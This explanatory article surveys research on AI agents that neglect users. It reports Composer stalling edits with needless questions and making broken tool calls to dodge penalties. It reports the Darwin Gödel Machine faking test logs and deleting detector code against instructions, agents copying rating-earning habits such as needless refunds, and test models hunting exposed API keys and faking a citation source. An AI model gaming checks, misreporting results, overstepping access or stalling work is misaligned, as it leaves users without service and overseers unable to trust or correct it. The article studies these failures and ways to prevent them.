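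A simulated user that gives away too much can also undermine the reward. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. They found that if the simulated user revealed the goal in reply to any question, the model tended to exploit this and did not learn to ask good questions. They therefore used a strict simulated user that disclosed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

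The model received no reward for staying silent and could lose reward if a reply made the true goal seem less likely. After training, it stepped in 1.3 times per task, down from 4.2, and the agent's success rate rose from 14.9% to 17.8%. When nobody asked anything, the agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks. So rewarding a model for gaining information can reduce its questions if most of its earlier ones were uninformative. Real users may be less consistent than a strict simulator, and none of these experiments measured how much the questions bothered people.

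### Composer and the edits it put off

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, saw its coding model, Composer, avoid work by asking questions while serving real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer on users' reactions. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests the result before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

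Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to users' code. At one point, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept favouring questions over edits, and the share of responses containing edits fell. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

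Cursor doesn't publish the formula, but simple numbers show how such a reward could work. Suppose Composer gets 1 for an edit that the user keeps, −1 for an edit that the user rejects, and 0 for a question. If Composer has a 40% chance of making a good edit, editing gets 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking gets a higher reward. If the user's answer raises that chance to 70%, editing gets 0.4 on average, which is better than asking again. If the answer leaves the chance at 40%, another question still gets a higher reward than an edit. But the user might well prefer the edit. If a good edit is worth 10 to the user and a bad one is worth −1 because the user has to discard it, trying is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 on average.

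Composer was avoiding a penalty and got no reward for gaining information. In this example, a question gets a reward of 0 however informative the reply is. A better measure of information would not have helped, because information was not part of the reward (b was already zero). Cursor had to change the reward Composer got for leaving the edit undone.

Composer also learned to avoid penalties for failure by making broken tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, and the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

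This is stronger evidence about deployed systems than any experiment with simulated users, but it comes from the company's own account. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long the problem lasted or how many users it affected. They report that training on live users improved Composer 1.5 overall, with 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages in a comparison between versions. They don't report the effect of fixing the question-asking problem separately.

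### Questions copied from examples

An assistant can ask needless questions even when no reward or penalty encourages them. In one case of goal misgeneralization, DeepMind's Gopher model asked "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2. It received no reward while it worked and had only ten examples to copy, each with two unknowns. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) report in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, so it hadn't just learned to ask two questions every time.

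Looking at when a model asks questions can help a designer tell these causes apart. Composer asked before risky edits, where a mistake would have brought a penalty. Gopher asked even when the sum was clear and a wrong answer carried no penalty. A model trained to seek information should ask most when the reply would change its next step or its confidence in the answer. Cursor's remedy would not have helped Gopher, which had no reward to correct. Gopher's prompt needed examples in which the right response was to answer without asking.

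## Agents that improve themselves

An agent that can improve itself could put off a user's request until it can do the job better, whereas an assistant that asks a needless question is still working on the request. Many agents would have some reason to delay, since self-improvement helps with almost any goal.

### Always better tomorrow

Suppose an agent can do one job for its user. The job is worth 10 if the agent does it today, and each day the agent spends improving itself doubles that value. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, doing the job tomorrow is worth 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, and doing it in ten days is worth about 9,260. The agent therefore waits, and it waits again the next day because it faces the same choice with larger numbers.

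Each day of waiting multiplies the value by 2 × the discount factor, so waiting is better whenever the discount factor is above one-half. Even an agent with a factor of 0.6, which values a reward a week away at less than 3% of the same reward today, would keep waiting. Because the next day is always better, the agent never does the job and earns nothing, although doing it on any day would have earned something.

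The philosopher John Pollock illustrated the same problem with a bottle of wine that improves forever. An immortal owner can always do better by waiting, and so never drinks it.

A fixed end date forces the agent to act, but it still waits until the last day. If it plans for a 30-day run, the user gets excellent work but has to wait a month for it.

Diminishing returns also give the agent a reason to stop. If a day of self-improvement raises the value of the job by a fraction g, waiting is better only when:

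(1 + g) × discount factor > 1

At a discount factor of 0.99, the daily gain g has to be above about 1% for the agent to spend another day improving itself. Suppose the first day of improvement adds 100% and the daily gain then halves, to 50%, 25% and so on. The eighth day would add only 0.8%, so the agent does the job after seven days. If the gains shrink more slowly, as 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and so on, the agent improves itself for about 98 days before doing the job. With these slower-shrinking gains and a discount factor of 0.999, it improves itself for about 998 days.

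The same threshold applies to an assistant that could serve its user every day. If each day's service is worth 10, serving forever is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1,000. Taking one day off to improve by 2% makes the total 0.99 × 1.02 × 1,000, or about 1,010, so the day off is worthwhile. An improvement of only 0.5% would make the total about 995, so the assistant should serve instead.

All these stopping points depend on the agent's discount factor, which may have little to do with the user's deadline. If a user needs the supplier report this afternoon and the agent spends even one day improving itself first, the report will arrive too late to be useful.

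### When the objective leaves out the user's work

An impatient agent can still neglect its user if its objective counts improvement and omits service. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study objectives that omit something the principal values. Their model has four parts:

1. The world has several attributes, and the principal is better off with more of any of them.
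2. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
3. The agent's objective counts only some of the attributes, and more of those always raises its score.
4. The agent keeps raising its score as far as it can, and nobody changes the objective.

They prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the agent could lower it a little more to raise an included attribute.

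Suppose an assistant has 100 hours of computing time a week to divide between serving its user and improving itself. The user values both, with diminishing returns, and the total value is √(service hours) + √(improvement hours). The assistant starts with 90 hours of service and 10 of improvement, worth 12.6 to the user, but its objective counts only improvement, so it keeps moving hours away from service. The user benefits at first, and the value peaks at 14.1 with 50 hours each. It then falls to 12.6 when 10 hours of service remain and to 10 when none do. An objective that counted only service would be just as incomplete and would end with no improvement.

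The user's loss in this example is limited because service can't fall below zero hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two conditions under which the loss is unlimited. First, for any level of welfare, however low, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse for the principal than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall that far. When both hold, the agent eventually takes the principal below that level, whatever incomplete objective the designers chose. A backlog of urgent requests could cause this kind of loss, since it can keep growing while the agent improves itself.

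The theorem concerns an agent that pursues its objective to the limit. The user in the example gained from the first 40 hours the assistant moved, so a designer who checked early would have seen no problem. In the model, a principal who can keep the omitted attributes fixed avoids the loss. For instance, an assistant that must always provide 90 hours of service can improve only by making better use of the other 10.

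Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a principal who regularly revises the objective to include whatever matters most at that point. They prove that this leads to steady gains if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often the objective is revised. If the agent might waste resources without limit, the safest course is to switch it off at once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their result among the arguments for limiting how hard a system optimises.

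### Four ways an agent can change

Most self-improving agents in current research are language models with other software around them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, distinguish four parts that can change after release:

- **Weights.** The agent sets itself practice tasks and trains on the results. Cursor's method of training Composer on users' reactions also changes the weights, but a company runs it.
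- **Memory.** The agent stores records of past tasks and consults them when it gets a similar one.
- **Tools.** The agent writes small programs and keeps them for later, or takes programs from the internet.
- **Workflow.** The agent changes the order of its steps, for example by answering three times and choosing the best answer.

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that has unintended and harmful results. They found it in all four parts, usually alongside real gains. After building up a memory, one coding agent solved 60% of a set of 50 software problems, up from 46%, but refused only 54.4% of requests to write malicious code, down from 99.4%. Another system revised its workflow over 20 rounds, and its score on a programming test rose from 81.6% to 93.3% while its refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow combined three attempts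 at each problem, and the step that chose between them tended to favour the most detailed one, even when the detail made it more harmful.

A 7-billion-parameter model that trained itself on coding tasks it had created also became less safe as training went on, although Shao and colleagues found nothing explicitly harmful in the practice data they examined. These results resemble Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, since safety, which the score omitted, got worse as the score rose. But the theorem doesn't explain the results, because the agents were not dividing a fixed resource between skill and safety.

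In the tests of tools, the agents' instructions included the line "Creating helpful tools will be rewarded." Each agent received a harmless task, during which it could write a tool, and then a similar task with a security risk. Averaged across eight models, the agents acted unsafely on the second task in 65.5% of cases. Some tools were faulty, and in other cases the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The instruction encouraged agents to make tools, much as a learning reward would, but Shao and colleagues didn't test the agents without it.

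### Agents that chase ratings

Shao and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to showing agents neglect a user. They gave agents a memory of which actions had earned high ratings, then tested them on 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case included three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In one customer service case, refunds had earned high ratings and explaining company policy had not. A customer then asked, "What is your exchange policy?" Some agents issued a refund, which did not answer the question and cost the company money.

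In a medical case, a user had been shot. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had earned better ratings than sending people to hospital. Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call the emergency services, explaining that a life-threatening injury mattered more than satisfaction scores.

The table shows how many of the ten cases in each field led to a response that another language model judged inappropriate in one of three runs. Human judges disagreed with its judgments on at most two cases per model.

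| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

Without the memories, none of the models gave an inappropriate response. Shao and colleagues think the models did better in finance because financial requests could involve crime or serious harm, which their safety training had prepared them for.

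The experiment shows that agents will copy whatever earned high ratings, but it doesn't measure how often they would pick up such a habit in practice, because the researchers wrote the memories themselves. In the example they published, the instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. An agent that issued a needless refund was pursuing the goal it had been given, so this is specification gaming.

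In a second version, an agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers. Its behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, then suddenly got worse. According to the logs, it had just granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This version is more realistic than the first, but the ratings still came from a language model. Shao and colleagues print a rater's instructions for the sale of a drone, which allow a high score only if the salesperson lies about what the drone can do. An agent that learned from such a rater would learn to lie however well its memory worked.

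Telling agents to treat their memories as references rather than rules reduced inappropriate responses, but only from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. A similar instruction raised the coding agent's refusals of malicious requests from 54.4% to 66.9% without changing its 60% success rate on software problems.

Memory can also make an agent more likely to invent results. Shao and colleagues gave two models 30 tasks that required broken tools. With a memory of about 1,300 plans from earlier tasks, each model made up results in three more tasks than it did without the memory. That difference is too small to establish much, but made-up results are especially dangerous when an agent uses its own records to judge whether it has improved.

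### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Faked results became a problem in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code. Schmidhuber had proposed a Gödel machine that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proof with a test. They begin with one simple coding agent, powered by a language model with fixed weights, and repeat five steps:

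1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own tests and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added better editing tools, made several attempts at each problem and used a model to choose between them.

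Two comparisons suggest that self-improvement contributed to these gains. When the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the changes, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, one bad change made later progress harder. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used during its self-improvement, so its improvements weren't specific to one test. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, raising the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%.

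The system went wrong when Zhang and colleagues asked it to improve something harder to measure. The language model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case in which the model faked a log of successful tests, later read it, and wrongly concluded that its code had passed.

Zhang and colleagues built a detector for imitated tool use. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its software added special markers to the record. If the markers also appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model must have been imitating a tool. An agent earned up to one point per task for avoiding such imitations. If it avoided them completely, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model, so the maximum average was 2.

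Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing fake tool output from the model's text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the detector found nothing and the model could go on inventing results.

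The agents could not see the detector's code during this run. Zhang and colleagues report that such gaming was more frequent when they could see it, so hiding a measure helps but doesn't make it reliable. Sakana AI says it caught the problem because the archive records every change. A person could read the deleted lines, which would be harder in a system that changed millions of weights.

### Checks from outside

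Later systems have had the same problem with their measures. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that edits the prompts, tools and settings around a language model. In round 10 of one experiment, an edit raised accuracy from 74.8% to 79.6% but involved reward hacking, which is close to specification gaming. The system detected the reward hacking and reduced it within two rounds.

AlphaEvolve improves its users' programs rather than itself, but it often finds such loopholes too. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one user found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant. A separate model checks each experiment for common loopholes before the experiment starts, but new ones still appear. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that coding agents also write solutions to fit the automated tests or exploit the tests, sometimes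 against instructions.

Other researchers have tried to repair self-improvement. *TAME* (2026) reports that selecting which memories to keep and reuse reduced misevolution without making the agent worse at its tasks. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside supervisor to models that train on tasks they set themselves. The supervisor, a separate language model, reviews the tasks, reasoning, answers and results. It points out errors and risks without giving solutions, and another step summarises its comments in the instructions for later rounds.

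Shi and colleagues used a version of Shao's test to measure how often each model was not swayed by high ratings in its memory. They compared the supervisor with a fixed set of written advice.

| Model | Before self-training | After self-training | With fixed advice | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
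| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 56.1% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 73.2% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 58.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 53.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 58.5% |

Self-training made five of the six models more likely to chase ratings, even though they trained on unrelated problems. The supervisor reversed much of this in the two Qwen3 models, and the larger one ended up more resistant to chasing ratings than it was at the start. That model's average coding score was only slightly lower with supervision (64.6%) than without it (65.5%). The resistance percentages move in steps of about 2.4 points, as they would in a test of 41 questions, so the smaller gains may reflect only one or two answers.

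The supervisor is useful because it judges the agent by something other than the agent's own score. But it is also a language model with a limited view, so an agent that learned to satisfy it would be optimizing another imperfect measure.

### Has any agent put off its user to improve itself?

These studies show that an agent can raise a number meant to measure improvement without improving in the way its designers wanted. The refunds and the deleted markers each came from a poor measure, and neither agent was delaying a job to do it better later. None of the studies documents a deployed system that neglected a user's request to improve itself.

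The experiments could hardly have shown such a delay. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of rounds and did not deploy the agents, so no users were waiting. Shao and colleagues list unnecessary use of resources among the outcomes they did not study. Composer did put off its users' edits after live training, but it did so to avoid a penalty for bad code.

Some agents would have a reason to delay work and improve themselves first if they had the choice. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best score rose to two and a half times its starting value, an average increase of about 6.8% a day. If the value of its work rose in proportion to its score, an agent with a daily discount factor of 0.99 would gain by improving for the whole two weeks before doing any work. Progress was uneven, however, and a score can't exceed 100%,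 so the incentive to delay would eventually end.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two newer designs. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a software problem, so time spent on a tool reduces the time left for the task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, guides its search by scoring whole family lines of agents. This can favour an agent for what its descendants might achieve over one that works better now. That makes sense in a search for better designs, but an assistant that judged its own time in the same way could keep preparing for future users and neglect the present one.

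If a deployed agent put improving itself ahead of its task, its user might notice only that the job was slow or unfinished. To detect the cause, providers would need records of what the agent changed and how long it spent on each change. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, lists records of changes reversed during deployment among the practices that are not yet routine. Researchers could test for the behavior directly by giving an agent a task with a deadline, letting it choose between doing the task and improving its tools, and measuring how it divided its time as the promised improvement grew.

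## Ways to keep learning within limits

Designers who know why a system neglects its user can often fix that one fault, as Cursor did when it changed Composer's reward. General remedies aim to prevent such faults before anyone has seen them, but no single remedy covers every cause. The causes include oversized bonuses for learning, objectives that contain only learning, duties to keep experimenting, ordinary goals that more information always helps achieve, and rewards that ignore the burden learning puts on the user.

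### Fading and capping the bonus

The agent that had a report worth 10 to deliver kept investigating because each step brought a bonus of 0.2, while delaying delivery by a step lost it only 0.1. If the designers halve the weight on the bonus every ten steps, the bonus falls to 0.1 after ten steps and the agent delivers the report. But the designers have to guess how long exploration will be useful, and in the game Carnival the agent needed to explore again late in training.

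A bonus for information gain shrinks as the agent learns, without needing a schedule. Caron and colleagues prove that as it does, the value the agent places on each situation approaches the value it would have under the task reward alone. The bonus shrinks more slowly in a more complicated world. For one class of models, it is proportional to n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation and an action, and α the smoothness of the world's behaviour. If α is 1 and d is 2, halving the bonus takes 16 times as many observations. If d is 8, it takes 1,024 times as many, so a bonus that is certain to vanish may still last longer than the user is willing to wait. An agent that chooses its observations well can sometimes do better than this rate.

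Exact information gain also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to revise all its beliefs after every observation. Caron and colleagues approximate it by the disagreement among several neural networks. A similar method failed against random images in Mavor-Parker's games, so the proof for exact information gain doesn't guarantee that an approximation will fade.

A reward that tracks noise never fades by itself. A schedule forces it down, but the agent may spend the whole schedule watching static and learn nothing that helps with the task before the reward is gone.

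A cap on the total reward for learning is more reliable. Suppose the agent can collect at most 0.5 in total. Whatever the reward measures, the agent then never gives up more than 0.5 of expected task reward to investigate, though noise can still use up the full amount. A cap on each individual reward doesn't set this limit, because small rewards can add up forever. Aslanides's agent, whose reward was capped in this way, still stopped to watch the noise. The drawback of a total cap is that an agent that has reached it gets no further reward for learning, even if the task later calls for exploration.

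Both methods work only on a bonus for learning. An agent with no other goal becomes indifferent when the bonus stops, while an agent that searches because searching improves its report still has a reason to search.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers can also choose a bonus that can't change which behaviour is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), and researchers call it potential-based shaping. The designers give every state a number, its potential, which reflects how promising the state is. At each step the agent then receives:

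added reward = discount factor × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

Suppose a research robot can go from its desk to a library, from there to an archive, and back to the desk. The desk has a potential of 0, the library 3 and the archive 5, and the discount factor is 1. The robot gets a reward of 3 for going to the library, 2 for going on to the archive, and −5 for returning to the desk. These rewards add up to 0 for each full lap, so the robot gains nothing by repeating it. If the designers had given rewards of 3 and 2 for the first two moves and deducted nothing for the return, each lap would have earned 5. Ng and colleagues mention a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for riding towards its goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

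The cancellation works for any route, not just loops. The added rewards along a route are

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀

where Φ₀ is the potential of the first state and Φₙ that of the last. If every plan starts at the desk and ends in a finished state with a potential of 0, every plan receives the same addition, and the plan that was best before is still best. The result also holds with discounting. The bonus is useful all the same, because an agent that is still learning gets hints long before it first completes the task. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. If an added reward doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best behaviour.

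Most curiosity rewards give an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places and deduct nothing when it leaves, so the agent can gain reward by moving in a loop. These bonuses also depend on what the agent has already seen. A bonus that is high on the first visit to a place and low on the tenth can't be calculated from a fixed number for each place.

Information gain comes closest. If the agent's beliefs count as part of the state, and the potential is minus their entropy, the undiscounted formula gives exactly the information gained. But the bonus doesn't cancel, because plans end with different amounts of knowledge. In the example with 20 bits to learn, an agent that learns everything collects 20, while one that learns nothing collects 0. To make the bonus cancel, the designers would have to subtract all of it when the task ends, and an ideal planner would then learn only what was worth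 learning for the task.

Shaping requires designers to know in advance which states are promising, and poorly chosen potentials can slow learning. Shaping also preserves any faults in the task reward. If that reward doesn't account for how long the user waits, the behaviour that earns the most reward still includes too much searching.

### Ranking the task above learning

Ranking the task above learning lets learning decide only between actions that are equally good for the task. Suppose an assistant has three plans. The first has an expected task reward of 10 and teaches it nothing, the second has 10 and teaches it 3 bits, and the third has 9.99 and teaches it 20 bits. Under the ranking, the assistant chooses the second. If it instead added a bonus of 0.1 per bit to the task reward, it would choose the third, which totals 11.99.

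Ranking the task above learning protects the user from a badly chosen weight because it uses no weight. It also gives the task priority in a system built mainly to learn. But exact ties between plans are rare, and an agent's estimates are seldom accurate enough to distinguish 10 from 9.99. Designers can allow some slack, so that learning decides among all plans within 1% of the best. The 1% must then apply to the whole task, because an agent that gave up 1% of the remaining value at each of 100 decisions would keep only 37% of the original value. The constrained method of Chen and colleagues is an approximate ranking over the whole task.

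Ranking the task above learning doesn't limit research that serves the task. The assistant will run a check that raises the chance of a correct report from 0.9999 to 0.99999, because even that small gain makes checking the better option for the task. If the designers also ranked accuracy above the user's time, the assistant would make the user wait an hour for a one-in-a-million improvement. It can weigh accuracy against time sensibly only if its objective penalizes delay.

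### Charging for the user's time

Penalizing an agent for the time and money it uses directly addresses the case where learning has no downside for the agent. The penalty gives an agent with an ordinary goal a reason to stop learning, and it also offsets a learning bonus if it is larger than the bonus. It is hard to decide how large the penalty should be.

In an earlier example, the chance of an error after n checks was 0.1 ÷ n. If the user actually loses 0.001 of the report's value by waiting for each check, their total loss from errors and waiting is 0.1 ÷ n + 0.001 × n. The table shows what happens when the agent uses the wrong figure for the loss from each check.

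| Price per check in the agent's objective | Checks made | User's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (ten times too high) | 3 | 0.036 |
| 0.001 (correct) | 10 | 0.020 |
| 0.0001 (ten times too low) | 32 | 0.035 |
| 0.00001 (a hundred times too low) | 100 | 0.101 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

Setting the weight on a user's time ten times too high or too low does about the same modest harm. But designers need different weights for different people. A pharmacist checking a dose may want the system to keep going through a tenth search, while someone settling an argument over dinner wants an answer after one. Few users could say how much weight a minute of their time should get, and a user who doesn't complain about a delay may have left. Too high a weight can also do more damage than the table suggests, since penalties on tool use can teach a model to give up on hard questions. In a recommender,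 the viewer who sees a bad test video is often not the one who benefits, so the system would have to count each person's loss separately. Assistance games also need a weight on the user's time.

A deadline or a budget is easier to state than a penalty for each action, but it gives the agent no reason to finish early. In Zhang's experiment with a broken search tool, the smaller models mostly answered on the last of their eight allowed actions.

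### Aiming for good enough

A satisficing assistant, one that settles for good enough, might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a correct report. If the chance of an error after n checks is again 0.1 ÷ n, it could deliver the report after two checks, when the report has a 95% chance of being correct.

The assistant could also make a thousand checks, since that plan passes the 95% threshold too. Satisficing lets it stop but doesn't require it to. And an assistant told to maximise its chance of being good enough is a maximiser again, like Bostrom's machine that keeps counting its ten paperclips.

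In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design that limits how hard an agent pursues its objective. It works in three steps:

1. The designers supply a base distribution, a set of actions with a probability for each, such as the ways in which competent people handle the task.
2. The agent ranks these actions by its objective.
3. It keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the distribution and picks from it at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

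Suppose the distribution contains 1,000 equally likely ways that human researchers have approached a supplier report. In one, the researcher never stopped checking. Because the objective counts only accuracy, that approach scores highest, and a maximiser always chooses it. With q at 10%, a quantilizer picks at random from the best 100, so it chooses the endless search once in a hundred times, which is ten times the human rate. Taylor proves that, for any kind of harm, the expected amount is at most 1/q times what the base distribution would produce. This limit holds even if the designers don't know what their objective leaves out, so it applies to harm from an oversized bonus as well as from free searches.

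The protection depends on the quality of the base distribution. If most human researchers dawdle, the quantilizer will too, and for a job that nobody has done before there may be no safe examples to copy. Lowering q to 1% improves performance but raises the chance of the endless search to one in ten. The bound also covers only single decisions, and the risk adds up over many. If the chance is one in a hundred per report, an assistant that writes 100 reports has a 63% chance of falling into an endless search at least once.

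Language models make the idea easier to try, because an ordinary model can supply the base distribution. If a program draws ten drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps a given kind of bad draft is at most ten times the chance of getting that kind in a single draw.

### Learning away from the user

Designers can keep a system from experimenting on its users by fixing its weights while people use it and training it separately. Users then don't receive random actions meant to help the system learn, and the system can't delay a user's request in order to retrain itself. Cohen and colleagues propose a similar division within one agent, with a trusted person, the mentor, doing the exploring.

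The division stops the experiments, but it doesn't remove habits the model has already learned. All the over-searching models described earlier had fixed weights when researchers tested them. A system with fixed weights can also still change through its memory. In the study by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent became far more willing to write malicious code after it had built up a memory of past tasks. Designers could freeze the memory as well, but then the assistant wouldn't remember what its user told it last week.

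Separation also means losing what a system can learn only from real users. Cursor's live training improved Composer overall, and Google's recommender found audiences for new videos by showing them to people. Paid testers can replace some of this, but their tastes may differ from the public's, and simulated users can give more information than real ones would. Testing each new version before release is a compromise, but it can miss problems. Cursor tests its versions, and users still received a version of Composer that asked questions to avoid risky edits.

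### Written rules

Developers can also write down which goals a system may have and train it to comply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version has a rule, "No other objectives", that allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from the document itself and from the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Forbidden goals include revenue for OpenAI, self-preservation and "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources". OpenAI gave the rule the highest level of authority, so no developer or user could override it.

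The rule's examples don't include learning, but the list isn't complete, and a model that did research for its own sake would break the rule. The rule permits such aims when they are "strictly instrumental" to following instructions, so a model could still run a two-hundredth search to make the user's report slightly more accurate. The rule therefore doesn't cover neglect of the user that comes from ordinary goals and searches that carry no penalty.

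Other passages of the same version come closer to addressing that problem. They say that the assistant and the user should agree on a scope before a long task. The scope must include a timer after which the assistant stops, and can include a maximum cost and a latest finishing time. In one example, an assistant asked to book a trip to London proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, then waits for approval. OpenAI counts even writing text as a possible side effect, because it can use up the user's time and money. The assistant needs explicit authorisation to start helper agents or modify itself. It should also avoid trivial clarifying questions.

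OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly cover the situation, so the new version starts from five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. A new section requires the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. OpenAI also dropped a separate section telling models to be curious, which thezvi would rather have seen promoted.

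Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling side effects, previously a rule nobody could override, is now a user-level principle that a user can explicitly waive. It also reports clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. The change suits a user who wants exhaustive research and is willing to wait, but the rule offers weaker protection if someone waives it without realising how long the work could take.

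Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character than on rules. Anthropic names curiosity among the traits it hopes Claude will have. It also asks Claude not to seek power in unauthorised ways, and not to influence the training of AI models, including its own training, in ways that the people Claude works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. The constitution is unusually specific about endless work. If activity keeps building up around a settled question, Claude may bring the work to an orderly close or seek a person's attention. This guidance doesn't set a limit on time or money.

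Neither company has published figures on how often its models obey these passages. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the document, and two of them match faults described earlier. Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the rules, as an outcome reward does when it makes useless searches more likely. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI released test scenarios with the article and believes the results show broad improvement over time. But the tests cover a long document with few examples, so they are weak evidence about when an agent stops searching during a long job. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI also admitted its models don't fully follow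 the 2026 revision.

Individual cases show that models break such rules. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes incidents that OpenAI disclosed from its own tests. One model searched a public repository for exposed API keys, the credentials that let programs use online services, and invented figures when it couldn't retrieve the real ones. Another had to find the names of large lakes online. It worked out the answer with its own code, then uploaded a file to the internet so that it had a source to cite. The search for keys resembles the credential gathering that OpenAI's rule forbids, while the second model faked its research rather than doing too much of it. OpenAI didn't say how often either behavior occurred.

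Experiments on how models ask questions and run searches are closer to the case of an AI neglecting its user. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions, although OpenAI's document advises against unnecessary ones. In Zhang's test with the broken search tool, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released before the constitution, almost never stopped searching unless prompted, while the later Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly in line with the evidence. Nobody has tested whether the constitution caused this difference, and the two models also differ in size and training.
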